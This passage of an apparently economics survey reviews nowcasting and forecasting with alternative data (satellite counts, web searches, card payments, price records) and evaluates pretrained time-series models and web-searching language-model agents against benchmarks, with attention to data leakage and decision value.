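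Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, seem to have benefited most. In the five trading days before a weak retailer reported, they borrowed many more of its shares, while individual investors bought more than they sold. Katona and colleagues compared these retailers with similar ones that the satellites didn't cover. After the data went on sale, short sellers anticipated bad news better, and individuals' purchases predicted the coming report less well. The shares also became more expensive to trade around earnings reports.

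Share prices didn't adjust to the news any sooner at first, but gradually began to as more investors adopted such data. Individuals who bought before bad news weren't necessarily irrational, because they didn't have the car counts.

### Web searches

Google Trends, a free service, shows searches for a term as a share of all searches in a given place and period, scaled so that the highest value is 100. If searches for "unemployment benefits" rise from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the index triples. The index falls if people search more for other things, even if the number looking for benefits stays the same.

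In an influential 2012 paper, Hyunyoung Choi and Hal Varian of Google added search indexes to simple seasonal autoregressions for car sales, new claims for unemployment benefits, travel and consumer confidence. The models with search data were typically 5 to 20 percent more accurate. People often search for a car or for unemployment benefits shortly before they buy or apply, so a link is plausible. But the autoregressions left out other official figures that forecasters usually have.

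Laurent Ferrara and Anna Simoni used web search data to estimate euro area GDP. They first selected the search series most closely related to GDP, then used a form of ridge regression to limit overfitting. The search data improved the estimates during the first four weeks of the quarter, when there was hardly any official data for that quarter. The gain disappeared once official figures arrived.

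Sanchez (2026), in *Nowcasting with Novel High-Frequency Data*, added three Google search indexes and data from Colombia's largest payment processor to nowcasts of the country's monthly economic activity. But past activity and traditional indicators, such as coffee, oil and cement production, remained the most influential predictors.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how estimates based on search data can go wrong. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a figure that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published with a delay of one to two weeks. Its developers tested 50 million search terms against 1,152 observations and kept 45 of the terms.

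With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they rise and fall with the same seasons as flu. Searches about high school basketball, for example, peak in winter. The system underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, which came in spring. Google revised the model, but in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the CDC's figures.

In 2014, David Lazer and colleagues examined why Google Flu Trends had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They blamed overfitting and changes to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related health searches and possible diagnoses. Such changes can raise the number of flu searches even when the number of people with flu stays the same.

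Suppose each case of flu used to produce two searches, and new suggestions from the search engine raise this to three. A model that still divides searches by two will estimate 50 percent too many cases. This is called drift, a gradual or sudden change in the relationship between an indicator and what it measures. Collecting data on more searches doesn't reduce the error, because the model overcounts the additional cases by the same proportion.

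A forecaster could have corrected much of this error, because it had the same sign in 100 of 108 weeks. Even an adaptive rule that adjusts each estimate by part of the last known error would have helped. Lazer and colleagues found that a simple forecast using only two-week-old CDC data was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the searches contained useful information. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

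### Card payments

Forecasters who want to predict consumption can measure it more directly with card payments than with web searches, which may not lead to a purchase. Banks and payment companies record purchases within days. Researchers total these purchases by week or month and compare their growth with growth in official consumption figures.

*Measuring Consumption with Credit Card Data* (Aladangady, Duque Gabriel and Wix, 2026) uses Federal Reserve data on more than 350 million US credit cards. Growth in average spending per active card explained 92 percent of the variation in monthly consumption growth from 2014 to 2025. The paper's measure of consumption excludes housing, health care, vehicles and other items that people rarely buy with credit cards or don't pay for directly. For retail sales, the figure was 71 percent. These percentages measure how closely the series moved together,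 not how well card spending would have forecast consumption. The period also includes the pandemic, and a very large swing shared by both series raises such percentages.

In *Nowcasting Norwegian Household Consumption with Debit Card Transaction Data*, a Norwegian central bank study, Aastveit, Fastbø and colleagues (2020) tested nowcasts of quarterly consumption growth from late 2011 to early 2020. They used every payment that Norwegians made at a physical terminal through BankAxept, the national debit card system, whose totals are available each week without delay. They compared these nowcasts with those from an autoregression and from models based on unemployment, car sales, business surveys, news and share prices.

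The gains depended on the date within the quarter:

- From the fifth week, nowcasts with weekly card data were significantly more accurate than the benchmarks.
- With monthly card totals, they were more accurate at the end of each of the three months, and the gain grew as the quarter went on.
- At the end of the quarter, about six weeks before the official figure came out, card data reduced the RMSE by almost 60 percent compared with the autoregression.

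Most of the other indicators did no better than the autoregression. Retail sales were the exception, improving on it by about 50 percent once all three months were known. But Norway publishes retail sales almost a month late and then revises them, so card data gave a slightly better nowcast much sooner.

The 60 percent may reflect the first quarter of 2020 more than normal times. Norway closed many businesses that quarter, and consumption fell by 10.2 percent. The card model's nowcast was almost exactly right, while the other models missed the collapse or gave it a very low probability.

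One such quarter can greatly affect a comparison of average errors. Suppose an autoregression misses by 1 point in 33 quarters and by 10 points in the last one, giving it an RMSE of about 2. A card model that misses by 1 point in all 34 quarters has an RMSE of 1, about half as large, even though it was more accurate in only one quarter. Policymakers may have most needed a good estimate in that quarter, but the average gain would be a poor guide to the card model's advantage in an ordinary one.

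Results elsewhere are also positive, though usually smaller. For Chile, *Nowcasting Economic Activity with Microdata* (Vivanco Vargas, Levenier Barría and Briones Molina, 2025) reduced the RMSE of nowcasts of annual growth in monthly activity by about 34 percent over 36 months. For Switzerland, *Nowcasting economic activity using transaction payments data* (Felber and Beyeler, 2023) combined card payments with transfers between banks. The value of these data for nowcasting the first published GDP figures depended on the state of the economy.

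In *The Use of Real Time Spending Sources for Economic Measurement*, Mallatt (2025) compared five commercial data sets at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Some of the card data were available within about 8 days, while official monthly consumption figures take three to four weeks. Forecasts that used these data were more accurate than simple autoregressions. During the pandemic downturn, the forecast errors were nearly as small as the BEA's routine revisions.

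### Individual prices

The records behind a consumer price index are official data, but they contain much more detail than the index. If one price in ten rises by 5 percent and the rest stay the same, the average rises by 0.5 percent. It rises by the same amount if only one price in twenty rises, but by 10 percent. Later inflation may differ between the two cases, because more firms have already adjusted their prices in the first.

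Gao and colleagues tested whether this detail helps forecast UK inflation. They used about 90,000 prices a month from January 1996 to December 2024, each for a particular item in a particular shop. Around 90 percent of prices don't change in a typical month.

Shops keep replacing products, so a model can't simply follow each price over time. The researchers instead described each month's price changes in 11 categories of goods and services, such as food and clothing. For each category, they calculated 11 numbers:

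- the share of prices that didn't change;
- the average of the changes that did occur;
- nine cut-offs that divide those changes, from the largest cuts to the largest increases, into ten equal groups.

Using the latest 12 months of each gives 11 × 11 × 12 = 1,452 predictors. The researchers fitted boosted trees to them separately for each horizon from 1 to 24 months, using at most the previous ten years of data. They chose the settings that had best forecast the last 48 known outcomes, so no later information could influence the choice.

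They compared the result with two other forecasts. One used only past inflation and could switch between several standard equations, including Atkeson and Ohanian's, which averages inflation over the past year. The other applied the same boosted trees to 36 economic and financial series, such as wages, energy prices and exchange rates.

A fourth forecast was a weighted average of all three. Its weights changed with each forecast's recent errors:

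new weight ∝ (0.98 × old weight + 0.02/3) × exp(−0.5 × absolute error),

rescaled so that the three weights add up to 1. If all three start at one third and miss by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points, their new weights are 37, 33 and 30 percent. The 0.02/3 gives every forecast a little weight each month, so one that has done badly for years can recover quickly when conditions change. For a forecast 12 months ahead, though, the error becomes known only a year later, and the weights react with the same delay.

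The table shows average absolute errors for monthly inflation, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for 2015–2019 and the second for 2020–2024.

| Months ahead | Past inflation | Economic series | Price records | All three combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.136 / 0.392 | 0.171 / 0.361 | 0.185 / 0.358 | 0.139 / 0.344 |
| 6 | 0.150 / 0.427 | 0.168 / 0.422 | 0.180 / 0.340 | 0.147 / 0.351 |
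| 12 | 0.156 / 0.424 | 0.188 / 0.466 | 0.176 / 0.416 | 0.156 / 0.412 |
| 24 | 0.178 / 0.581 | 0.191 / 0.411 | 0.227 / 0.427 | 0.172 / 0.427 |

Before 2020, past inflation alone gave better forecasts than either the price records or the economic series at all 24 horizons. After 2020, the price records gave better forecasts than past inflation alone at 23 horizons, by up to about 40 percent. The economic series did so at 19 horizons, and their average improvement across all 24 was 10.5 percent.

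These gains arose because the benchmark became much less accurate, and none of the methods improved. For forecasts 24 months ahead, the error of the forecast based on past inflation more than tripled, while the error of the forecast based on price records nearly doubled.

The combined forecast was the safest choice. Before 2020, it was about as accurate as a forecast based on past inflation alone. After 2020, it was more accurate at every horizon, by 16 percent on average. Putting all the predictors into a single set of boosted trees worked less well, especially before 2020, probably because of overfitting.

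To measure what the price records added, the researchers also combined the other two forecasts without them. Adding the price records made no difference on average before 2020. Afterwards, it reduced errors at 19 of the 24 horizons, but by only 2.9 percent on average. This improvement is statistically significant, though much smaller than the gain over forecasting from past inflation alone. More than a third of the improvement came from the calendar month, which the model used together with the price data, and none came from the share of prices that didn't change.

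None of the forecasts, including those based on price records, predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. Those based on price records did better in 2023 and 2024, when they predicted a gradual decline while the forecast based on past inflation stayed too high. By the end of 2024, the forecast based on past inflation was again more accurate. Gao and colleagues conclude that individual prices are valuable only after large shocks. This fits theories in which firms respond differently to large and small shocks, but the evidence comes from a single surge in one country.

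### Why past accuracy may not last

Most of these sources are recent. Monthly images of night lights begin in 2012, and two of the five data sets in Mallatt's comparison start in 2018 and 2019. These records cover the pandemic but few, if any, other recessions. ESCoE's *Nowcasting using real-time data*, a British project, lists short histories among the main difficulties, along with noise and seasonal patterns within both the month and the year. With only a few years of data, it is hard to tell a normal December from an unusually good one. The project nevertheless found that debit card spending and online job advertisements help track UK retail sales, GDP and vacancies.

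The samples are large but not representative. An official survey selects households or firms so that their answers reflect the whole population, while a card company records whoever uses its cards. Suppose 70 percent of spending is by card and grows by 5 percent, while the rest is in cash and shrinks by 5 percent. Total spending grows by 2 percent, but the card data will show 5 percent growth however many cards they cover.

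A constant gap like this does little harm because a regression can allow for it, but a changing gap is much harder to handle. BankAxept's share of the value of Norwegian card payments fell from 78 percent in 2006 to 58 percent in 2019, which by itself reduced measured growth by about 2.3 percentage points a year. If that shift speeds up, the nowcast will be too low until enough new data arrive to correct it.

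Researchers can reduce these problems. Aladangady and colleagues used spending per active card because the number of cards in their data kept rising, and included only the 13 banks that reported throughout. They found that data from a single bank can be very noisy. Mallatt got a stronger signal by combining several companies' data. Using several suppliers also gives a statistical office some protection if one closes or changes its terms, though an outside forecaster may be able to afford only one.

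Early data usually become less useful as official figures arrive, as searches did in the euro area and lights did in the export study. VoxDev describes a GDP nowcast in which the most informative data arrived around the middle of the period. Digital payments were useful for early estimates, but official GDP figures then shifted those estimates sharply. The Norwegian card data kept their advantage for longer because the official consumption figure came out late.

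Evidence from the oil market suggests that traders can learn part of the news in an official release from earlier data. Traders use satellite images to estimate how much crude oil the United States has in storage, but clouds make the estimates less accurate. Katona and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, which found that oil prices respond more to the government's inventory figures after cloudy weeks than after clear ones. This is probably because traders have already worked out part of the official figure after a clear week.

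## Pretrained time-series models and language models as forecasters

Many of the new data sources go back only a few years, which is too little history to estimate a flexible equation. Forecasters can instead use a pretrained time-series model, which its developers have already trained on a huge number of mostly unrelated series, and apply it to a new series without estimating anything. They can also ask a language model with web search what next month's inflation will be.

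### Forecasting without refitting

An autoregression estimates from each series' own past how much of a gap from the average persists, whereas a pretrained model has already learned from other series how patterns tend to continue. Suppose one series runs 2, 4, 2, 4 and another runs 1, 2, 3, 4. Both end in 4, but a good pretrained model forecasts 2 for the first and 5 for the second. It uses the same parameters for both forecasts, and only the history it receives differs.

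In training, the model gets the first part of a series and forecasts the rest, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Google's TimesFM-3, released on August 31, 2026, was trained on more than a trillion data points. These included Wikipedia page views, Google searches and artificial series, according to Ebrahim and El-Kotory's *Foundation or Formula?* (2026).

Many of these models use the transformer, the type of network behind language models, which works on sequences of separate pieces. Chen and Wang describe two ways to turn a series of numbers into such pieces. The first version of Amazon's Chronos assigns each value to one of a fixed set of intervals and treats the intervals like words, which loses some precision. TimesFM groups consecutive values into patches, with 32 values per patch in TimesFM-3.

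TimesFM-3 forecasts nine cut-offs, from a value that the outcome should stay below 10 percent of the time to one that it should stay below 90 percent of the time. A common way to train a model to do this is to penalize misses unequally. For the 90 percent cut-off q and an outcome y, the penalty is

0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.1 × (q − y) if y is below q.

Raising q by a small amount d lowers the loss by 0.9d when the outcome is above q and raises it by 0.1d when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when outcomes below q are nine times as likely as outcomes above it, so the best q is the true 90 percent cut-off. The median, which is the 50 percent cut-off, serves as the single forecast.

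Pretrained models do very well on general tests. In a July 2026 snapshot of the GIFT-Eval benchmark that Chen and Wang report, Chronos-2 had about half the loss of a rule that repeats last season's values, while an automatically chosen ARIMA model had only 9 percent less loss than that rule. (ARIMA models forecast from a series' past values and past errors, and the adaptive rule is a special case.) But in *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) count only 6 economic data sets among GIFT-Eval's 55. Inflation has no cycle as dependable as the daily pattern in electricity use.

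A user can ask a language model with web search for a forecast in words, and the model can look up recent statistics, read the news and do some arithmetic before it answers. Unlike a model fed only past numbers, it can take account of a strike or a central banker's speech. It also makes the forecast itself, whereas a language model used to score news leaves the forecast to a separate equation.

### Two kinds of leakage

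In tests on past data, both kinds of model can benefit from information that nobody had at the time. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) distinguishes two forms of this data leakage.

In the first, the training data already contain the outcome. Suppose a model's training data include US inflation up to 2023. A researcher gives the model the figures up to December 2020 and asks for a forecast of 2021. The model may predict a surge simply because the same series continued that way in training. Leaving out US inflation wouldn't fully solve the problem, since inflation surged in many other countries at the same time.

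Such overlap is common. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite a study of 401 data sets that researchers had used to test 22 pretrained models, which found that only about 6 percent had never appeared in any model's training data. Public benchmarks rely on developers to report the overlap. Shchur and colleagues see no practical alternative, because nobody has yet solved the problem of identifying a model's training data from the finished model. Training on a series' earlier history isn't leakage in itself, since forecasters had that history too. The safest test uses outcomes published after the training data end.

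The second form comes from revised figures, such as US growth in the third quarter of 2026, which was revised from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Suppose half of any gap between growth and 2 percent persists into the next quarter. A forecaster working from the original figure in early November would have predicted 2.7 percent for the fourth quarter, while a model given the revised figure would predict 3.15 percent. If the revised figure is closer to the truth, a test that uses it gives the model an unfair advantage.

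Training on revised figures can also make a model less accurate in use. Suppose true growth has variance 4, and the first published figures add an unrelated error with variance 1. If growth next quarter responds to true growth with a coefficient of 0.5, it responds to the first figures with a coefficient of only 0.5 × 4/(4 + 1) = 0.4. A model that learned 0.5 from revised data will therefore react too strongly to each new release, and a test that also uses revised data won't detect the problem.

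Few developers of pretrained models have dealt with data revisions. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) examines how such a model should learn from figures that become final at different dates, and how it could forecast a particular release of a figure, such as the first.

### MACROCAST, a model without leakage

Carriero and colleagues built MACROCAST to rule out both forms. It has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2 and 330 million for TimesFM-3, so retraining it every month takes little compute.

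They first trained it on about ten million artificial series, including trends with seasonal cycles, smooth random curves, sudden steps, isolated spikes and series that drift back to an average. Because this stage used no real data, the model couldn't memorize real outcomes. The stage took about 28 hours on one graphics processor.

The second stage adapts the model to the US economy. The researchers repeat it for every month in the test:

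1. Take the FRED-MD data set exactly as it stood that month.
2. Estimate standard econometric models on it. These are a factor model, autoregressions for single series, and vector autoregressions (VARs), which forecast each series from the past values of many.
3. Simulate artificial histories from these models, and make more by joining random stretches of the real data. This gives 2,100 artificial data sets, each 400 months long.
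4. Train the model further on random pieces of these data sets, which takes nine minutes, and then make the forecasts.

The artificial histories are necessary because a few hundred months of real data are far too few for this kind of training.

MACROCAST processes a series one month at a time and keeps a running summary H of the past. When a new figure x arrives, it updates the summary by

Hₜ = A(xₜ)Hₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ)xₜ.

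The adaptive rule has the same form, with H as the forecast, A = 1 − γ and B = γ. MACROCAST's summary contains many numbers instead of one, and its A and B depend on the incoming data, so the model can correct a larger share of some surprises than of others.

The researchers forecast 123 monthly series from August 1999 to December 2024, for the current month and up to twelve months ahead. They compared the forecasts with the figures available about six months after each target month, and left out the first half of 2020. MACROCAST had a lower RMSE than a one-lag autoregression for roughly 80 percent of the combinations of series and horizon. The share was 86 percent one month ahead and about 75 percent a year ahead.

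The table shows RMSEs relative to that autoregression. The first number in each cell is for one month ahead and the second for twelve. The Bayesian VAR limits overfitting by shrinking its coefficients, much as ridge regression does.

| Series | MACROCAST | Chronos-2 | Factor model | Bayesian VAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median of all 123 | 0.97 / 0.995 | 0.98 / 0.996 | 0.98 / 1.01 | 0.99 / 1.03 |
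| Payroll employment | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 1.02 | 0.86 / 1.04 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 1.05 |
| Industrial production | 0.99 / 1.00 | 1.01 / 1.02 | 0.97 / 1.02 | 0.96 / 1.04 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 1.01 | 1.58 / 1.04 | 1.56 / 1.13 |
| Housing (median) | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 1.02 | 0.92 / 1.03 |

MACROCAST improves on the autoregression for most series, but usually by very little. The median gain is about 3 percent one month ahead and half a percent a year ahead. The gain is much larger for payroll employment, where the error is 25 percent lower one month ahead. The factor model and the Bayesian VAR are useful at short horizons, but from three months ahead they are slightly less accurate than the autoregression for the typical series. Both forecast the federal funds rate very poorly, partly because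 the researchers transformed the data in a way that suits some series better than others.

MACROCAST beats Chronos-2 in most direct comparisons, though the medians hardly differ. Chronos-2 may have trained on some of the outcomes it was forecasting, while MACROCAST can't have. Their similar accuracy suggests that any leakage doesn't give Chronos-2 a large advantage overall, although MACROCAST's monthly adjustment to US data could be offsetting such an advantage. Chronos-2's large lead on housing is harder to judge. Carriero and colleagues suggest that its broader training data may partly explain the lead, but those data could have helped either by containing useful patterns or by including the housing outcomes themselves.

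MACROCAST gained most of its advantage around the 2001 recession and the 2008–09 financial crisis. In calm expansions, the autoregression was hard to beat. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates steadily in 2022 and 2023, MACROCAST predicted the federal funds rate much less accurately than the autoregression did.

A one-lag autoregression is also an easy benchmark to beat, and the study doesn't compare MACROCAST with any survey of forecasters. Some hindsight remains, because the people who designed the artificial series knew what kinds of shocks economies had suffered since 1999. The method also didn't exist when the test period began, just as the elastic net didn't exist in the 1990s.

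Other pretrained models for economics don't meet this standard. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, built BISTRO by fine-tuning a transformer on its own economic database. BISTRO correctly predicted that the inflation surge of 2021 would last, but Carriero and colleagues count it among the models that don't exclude both kinds of leakage.

### TimesFM-3 in 2025 and 2026

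Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested TimesFM-3 mainly on 7,200 artificial series, which can't have been in its training data. They generated the series from nine known processes and compared the model's forecasts with those of several classical methods.

For forecasts up to 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3 was the safer choice. For each process and length of history, its average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times the best in at least one case. The classical methods did worst with only two years of monthly data, which is too little to estimate a seasonal pattern. With at least four years of data from a standard seasonal process, automatic ARIMA was 21 to 24 percent more accurate than TimesFM-3. Pretraining therefore seems to help most when a series is short.

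TimesFM-3's forecasts were less reliable further ahead. On series that had leveled off near 200, its average forecast fell to 128 by the 48th step, and two other pretrained models also predicted a decline. Nobody knows what in the models causes this.

The researchers then used actual data. They gave each method 240 months of history for 101 US series, ending in December 2024, and had it forecast the next 18 months. For each series, they divided the method's average absolute error by the average error a simple rule had made on that series in the past.

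Automatic ARIMA came first, with an average of 0.540. The pretrained model TiRex and a combination of three classical methods both scored 0.556, and TimesFM-3, also pretrained, scored 0.607. The difference between ARIMA and TimesFM-3 was not statistically significant. Much of the difference came from a few series in which TimesFM-3 extrapolated a recent movement too far, such as the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates.

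Chronos-2 and TiRex came out during those 18 months, so the researchers also looked at November 2025 onward, after both releases. Automatic ARIMA was again first, at 0.722, and TimesFM-3 scored 0.857, behind every method except the naive ones. (TimesFM-3 itself came out after the whole period, but its documented real-world training data end in 2023.)

These results look worse for pretrained models than those in the MACROCAST study, but the two don't contradict each other. MACROCAST was not in this test, and TimesFM-3 gets no monthly adjustment to economic data. Automatic ARIMA is also a stronger benchmark than a one-lag autoregression, because it selects how many past values and errors to use and whether to forecast changes instead of levels.

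Carriero and colleagues mostly scored forecasts of changes and growth rates, while Ebrahim and El-Kotory scored forecasts of raw levels. If a method overestimates a price index's monthly rise by 0.1 points every month, its forecast of the monthly change is always off by 0.1 points, but its forecast of the level is 1.8 points too high after 18 months. Scoring levels therefore gives much more weight to errors in the trend.

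The timing probably matters most. The MACROCAST study covers about 300 forecast dates over 25 years, and the TimesFM-3 test covers one. The 101 series in the TimesFM-3 test all cover the same 18 months of US history, so they are far from 101 independent tests. Since MACROCAST's advantage came and went from year to year, a single window could easily have favored either kind of model. The TimesFM-3 test also used data as revised by August 2026.

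### Language models and the past

Leakage affects both language models that score old news and those that make forecasts. In 2024, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici found that a language model's inflation forecasts had a lower mean squared error than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. They raised the leakage problem themselves, according to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of why forecasters missed the 2021 inflation surge. Without a test on outcomes from after the model's training, their result can't show that the model would have beaten the panelists at the time.

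*Who Saw It Coming?* avoids part of the leakage problem by giving one language model several personas and comparing their forecasts. If leakage raises every persona's inflation forecast by the same amount, the differences between them don't change. The comparison can therefore measure how a persona changes a forecast, but not whether any forecast would have been accurate. The method fails if some personas' forecasts draw more than others on the model's knowledge of later events.

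Researchers can also measure the leakage. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four checks. One compares GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 over a period that only GPT-4o's training data cover. Another builds a currency portfolio using only the returns the model has memorized, as a benchmark for how much memorization alone could earn. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* distinguishes whether a model has memorized outcomes from whether that memorization affects its forecasts. Its measure of memorization falls sharply for outcomes after the end of the training data, as it should.

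### Sixteen indicators, hour by hour

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, avoided the problem by asking language models to estimate figures that nobody had published yet. Their test, LiveMacroEval, covers releases of 16 US indicators from December 2025 to early May 2026. Four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B) estimated each figure every hour until its release.

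The main benchmark was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of the economists whom the financial data company Bloomberg surveys before each release. It is demanding because the economists can revise their forecasts until shortly before publication.

To combine the 16 indicators, the researchers weighted them by their effect on share prices. When consumer price inflation comes in one standard deviation above the consensus, futures on the S&P 500 share index typically fall by about 0.11 percent around the release. Suppose inflation is two standard deviations above the consensus and the futures fall by 0.20 percent. An agent that expected a surprise of one standard deviation implied a fall of 0.11 percent, so its error is 0.09. The consensus implies no surprise and no price change, so its error is 0.20. If A and C are the sums of the agent's and the consensus's squared errors, the score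 is

(C − A)/(C + A) = (0.0400 − 0.0081)/(0.0400 + 0.0081) = 0.66.

A score of zero means a tie with the consensus. GPT-5's score of +0.004 is indistinguishable from a tie and corresponds to a squared error 0.8 percent lower than the consensus's. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about −0.03, and Qwen3-80B scored −0.12, about the same as an automatic ARIMA model. With estimates from the day before each release, GPT-5 fell to −0.017, below Qwen3-235B at −0.007. Zhao and colleagues' intervals around the main scores account for uncertainty about how share prices respond but not for the small number of releases, so they are probably too narrow.

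Consumer prices and a survey of manufacturers' purchasing managers carry 61 percent of the weight in this score, so the separate indicators are more informative than the total. On average, the four agents improved on the consensus for only 4 of the 16 indicators: the manufacturing survey, industrial production, building permits and sales of existing homes. Consumer prices, retail sales and the consumer spending price index that the Federal Reserve targets accounted for 87 percent of their overall shortfall.

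The economists' consensus price forecasts left very little room for improvement. The consensus missed consumer price inflation by at most 0.1 points in four of the five months scored, and it was exactly right on the other price index in four of the five.

The agents also missed sudden reversals. The next table shows three releases from early 2026 and the last estimate before each, as percentage changes from the previous month.

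| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

All four agents' forecasts were wrong in the same direction each time because they stayed too close to the recent trend, as an adaptive forecaster's would. The economists' forecasts were more accurate on all three, though they also missed the fall in industrial production.

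Some errors were specific to one agent. Qwen3-235B kept its unemployment estimate at 3.9 percent for two months while the actual rate was 4.3 to 4.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated growth of 4.24 percent for the last quarter of 2025. The consensus was 2.8 percent, and the first official figure was 1.4 percent.

The agents look somewhat better when measured by plain forecast errors. For the February and March releases, all four ended up closer than the consensus to the actual figures for payroll employment, producer prices and the survey of service companies. None beat the consensus on consumer prices by this measure, although GPT-5's estimates did slightly better than the consensus on the score based on share prices. With so few releases, the choice of measure can change which forecaster looks better.

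Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly $1 bets on the prediction market Polymarket. All four agents made money betting on GDP growth in the first quarter of 2026, and three of them did better than the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow. GPT-5 alone placed 1,423 bets in one month's window, but they all depended on the same published growth figure, so the result is less convincing than the number of bets makes it look. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, which uses daily oil prices and weekly gasoline prices, beat every agent.

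The agents could have found published nowcasts online and copied them, but three tests found no sign of this. For example, their estimates didn't move towards the published ones as a release approached, as they should have if the agents were copying. In a separate set of GPT-5's written explanations, 604 contained both a calculation and a forecast, and the forecast differed from the calculated figure in about 70 percent of them. In one, GPT-5 calculated a level of GDP and then lowered it because of "mixed signals". Professional forecasters make similar adjustments, and the machine-learning comparison with their surveys suggested that they rely too much on their own judgment.

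### One agent or a team

In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues tried two other designs, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent scored −0.080. Adding a financial analysis tool raised the score to −0.055, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team in which one agent coordinated a researcher and a checker scored +0.020, slightly better than the consensus.

The team departed less from the consensus than the single agent did. The team predicted surprises averaging 0.26 standard deviations and got the direction right 54 percent of the time, while the single agent predicted surprises averaging 0.97 and got the direction right 38 percent of the time. Actual surprises averaged 0.62.

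A short calculation shows why size matters. If the outcome differs from the consensus by S and the agent departs from the consensus by D, the agent's squared error is lower by

S² − (S − D)² = 2SD − D².

Suppose every surprise has size s, every departure has size d, and the direction is right a share p of the time. The average gain is then 2sd(2p − 1) − d², which is positive only if

d < 2s(2p − 1).

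With s = 0.62 and p = 0.54, the departures would have to be smaller than about 0.10. The team's were more than twice that, so by this rough measure they were still too large. The team must have done better on the larger surprises or on the releases that matter most for share prices, but two months is too short a period to tell whether that was skill.

All the language models in these tests date from 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do now. Stronger models may well avoid errors such as repeating the same unemployment estimate for two months. They have much less room to improve on consumer prices, where the consensus was already almost exactly right in most months.

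## From forecast accuracy to less uncertain decisions

A method that lowers the RMSE of year-ahead growth forecasts from 2.0 to 1.8 percentage points cuts the mean squared error by 19 percent, because 1.8² is 3.24 and 2.0² is 4. That would be a good result, given that Bianchi and colleagues' machine-learning model improved on the median professional forecast of growth by 12 percent. But if errors follow a bell curve, 90 percent of outcomes fall within 1.645 RMSEs of the forecast, and this range narrows only from about ±3.3 points to ±3.0. A firm with a growth forecast of 2 percent would expect growth between −1.0 and 5.0 percent instead of between −1.3 and 5.3.

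### Three kinds of uncertainty

Those ranges cover only random variation around a forecast whose typical error the firm knows. The firm may also be unsure which model is right, and events may occur that nobody had assigned a probability to.

Doubt about which model is right can cancel the whole gain. Suppose two models each have an RMSE of 1.8 points, one predicts 3 percent growth and the other 1 percent, and the firm has no reason to prefer either. Its best forecast is 2 percent, which is one point away from whichever model is right. The square of that distance adds 1 to the error variance of 3.24, which raises the RMSE to 2.06 points.

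The calculation leaves out events that can't be given a probability. Economists often call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. A range based on Norway's forecast errors up to 2019 would have made no allowance for the collapse in consumption there in early 2020. Better forecasts of ordinary quarters don't help with such events, and they could do harm if a firm holds less cash because the range is narrower.

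### When a better forecast changes the choice

Suppose a shop orders a seasonal product once, and loses $9 in profit for each unit it runs short and $1 for each unit left over. Ordering one more unit saves $9 if demand exceeds the order and costs $1 if it doesn't. The expected saving equals the expected cost when demand has a 90 percent chance of being below the order, so the shop needs to know the 90th percentile of demand, not the average.

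If the forecast is 100 units with an RMSE of 20, the best order is about 126. With an RMSE of 18, it is about 123. The average cost of ordering too much or too little is

(9 + 1) × 0.1755 × RMSE,

where 0.1755 is the height of the standard bell curve at its 90 percent cut-off. The cost falls from $35.10 to $31.60 per order. The saving is 10 percent rather than 19, because the shop's losses grow in proportion to its errors and not to their squares. A chain that places 10,000 such orders a year saves $35,000, while a single shop would hardly notice.

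In a yes-or-no decision, a more accurate forecast is useful only if it changes the choice. Suppose a recession, meaning growth below zero, would cost a firm $1 million, and it can protect itself for $150,000. Protection pays if the chance of recession is above 15 percent. With a growth forecast of 2 percent and an RMSE of 2.0, the chance is 15.9 percent, so the firm buys protection. With an RMSE of 1.8, the chance is 13.3 percent, so the firm doesn't buy it and saves about $17,000 on average. If protection cost $50,000, the firm would buy it with either forecast, and if it cost $400,000, with neither, so in both cases the extra accuracy would be worth nothing to the firm that year.

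A better method usually changes the central forecast too, so its value depends on how often it moves the probability across the firm's threshold and whether those moves are correct. After the interest rate increases of 2022, some of the series in Goulet Coulombe's LGB+ model signaled a recession that did not happen. A firm that bought protection in response would have paid for protection it did not need.

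### Forecasting the whole range

Both decisions need more than a single number. A density forecast gives a probability for each range of outcomes, so the shop can find its 90 percent cut-off and the firm can find its chance of recession.

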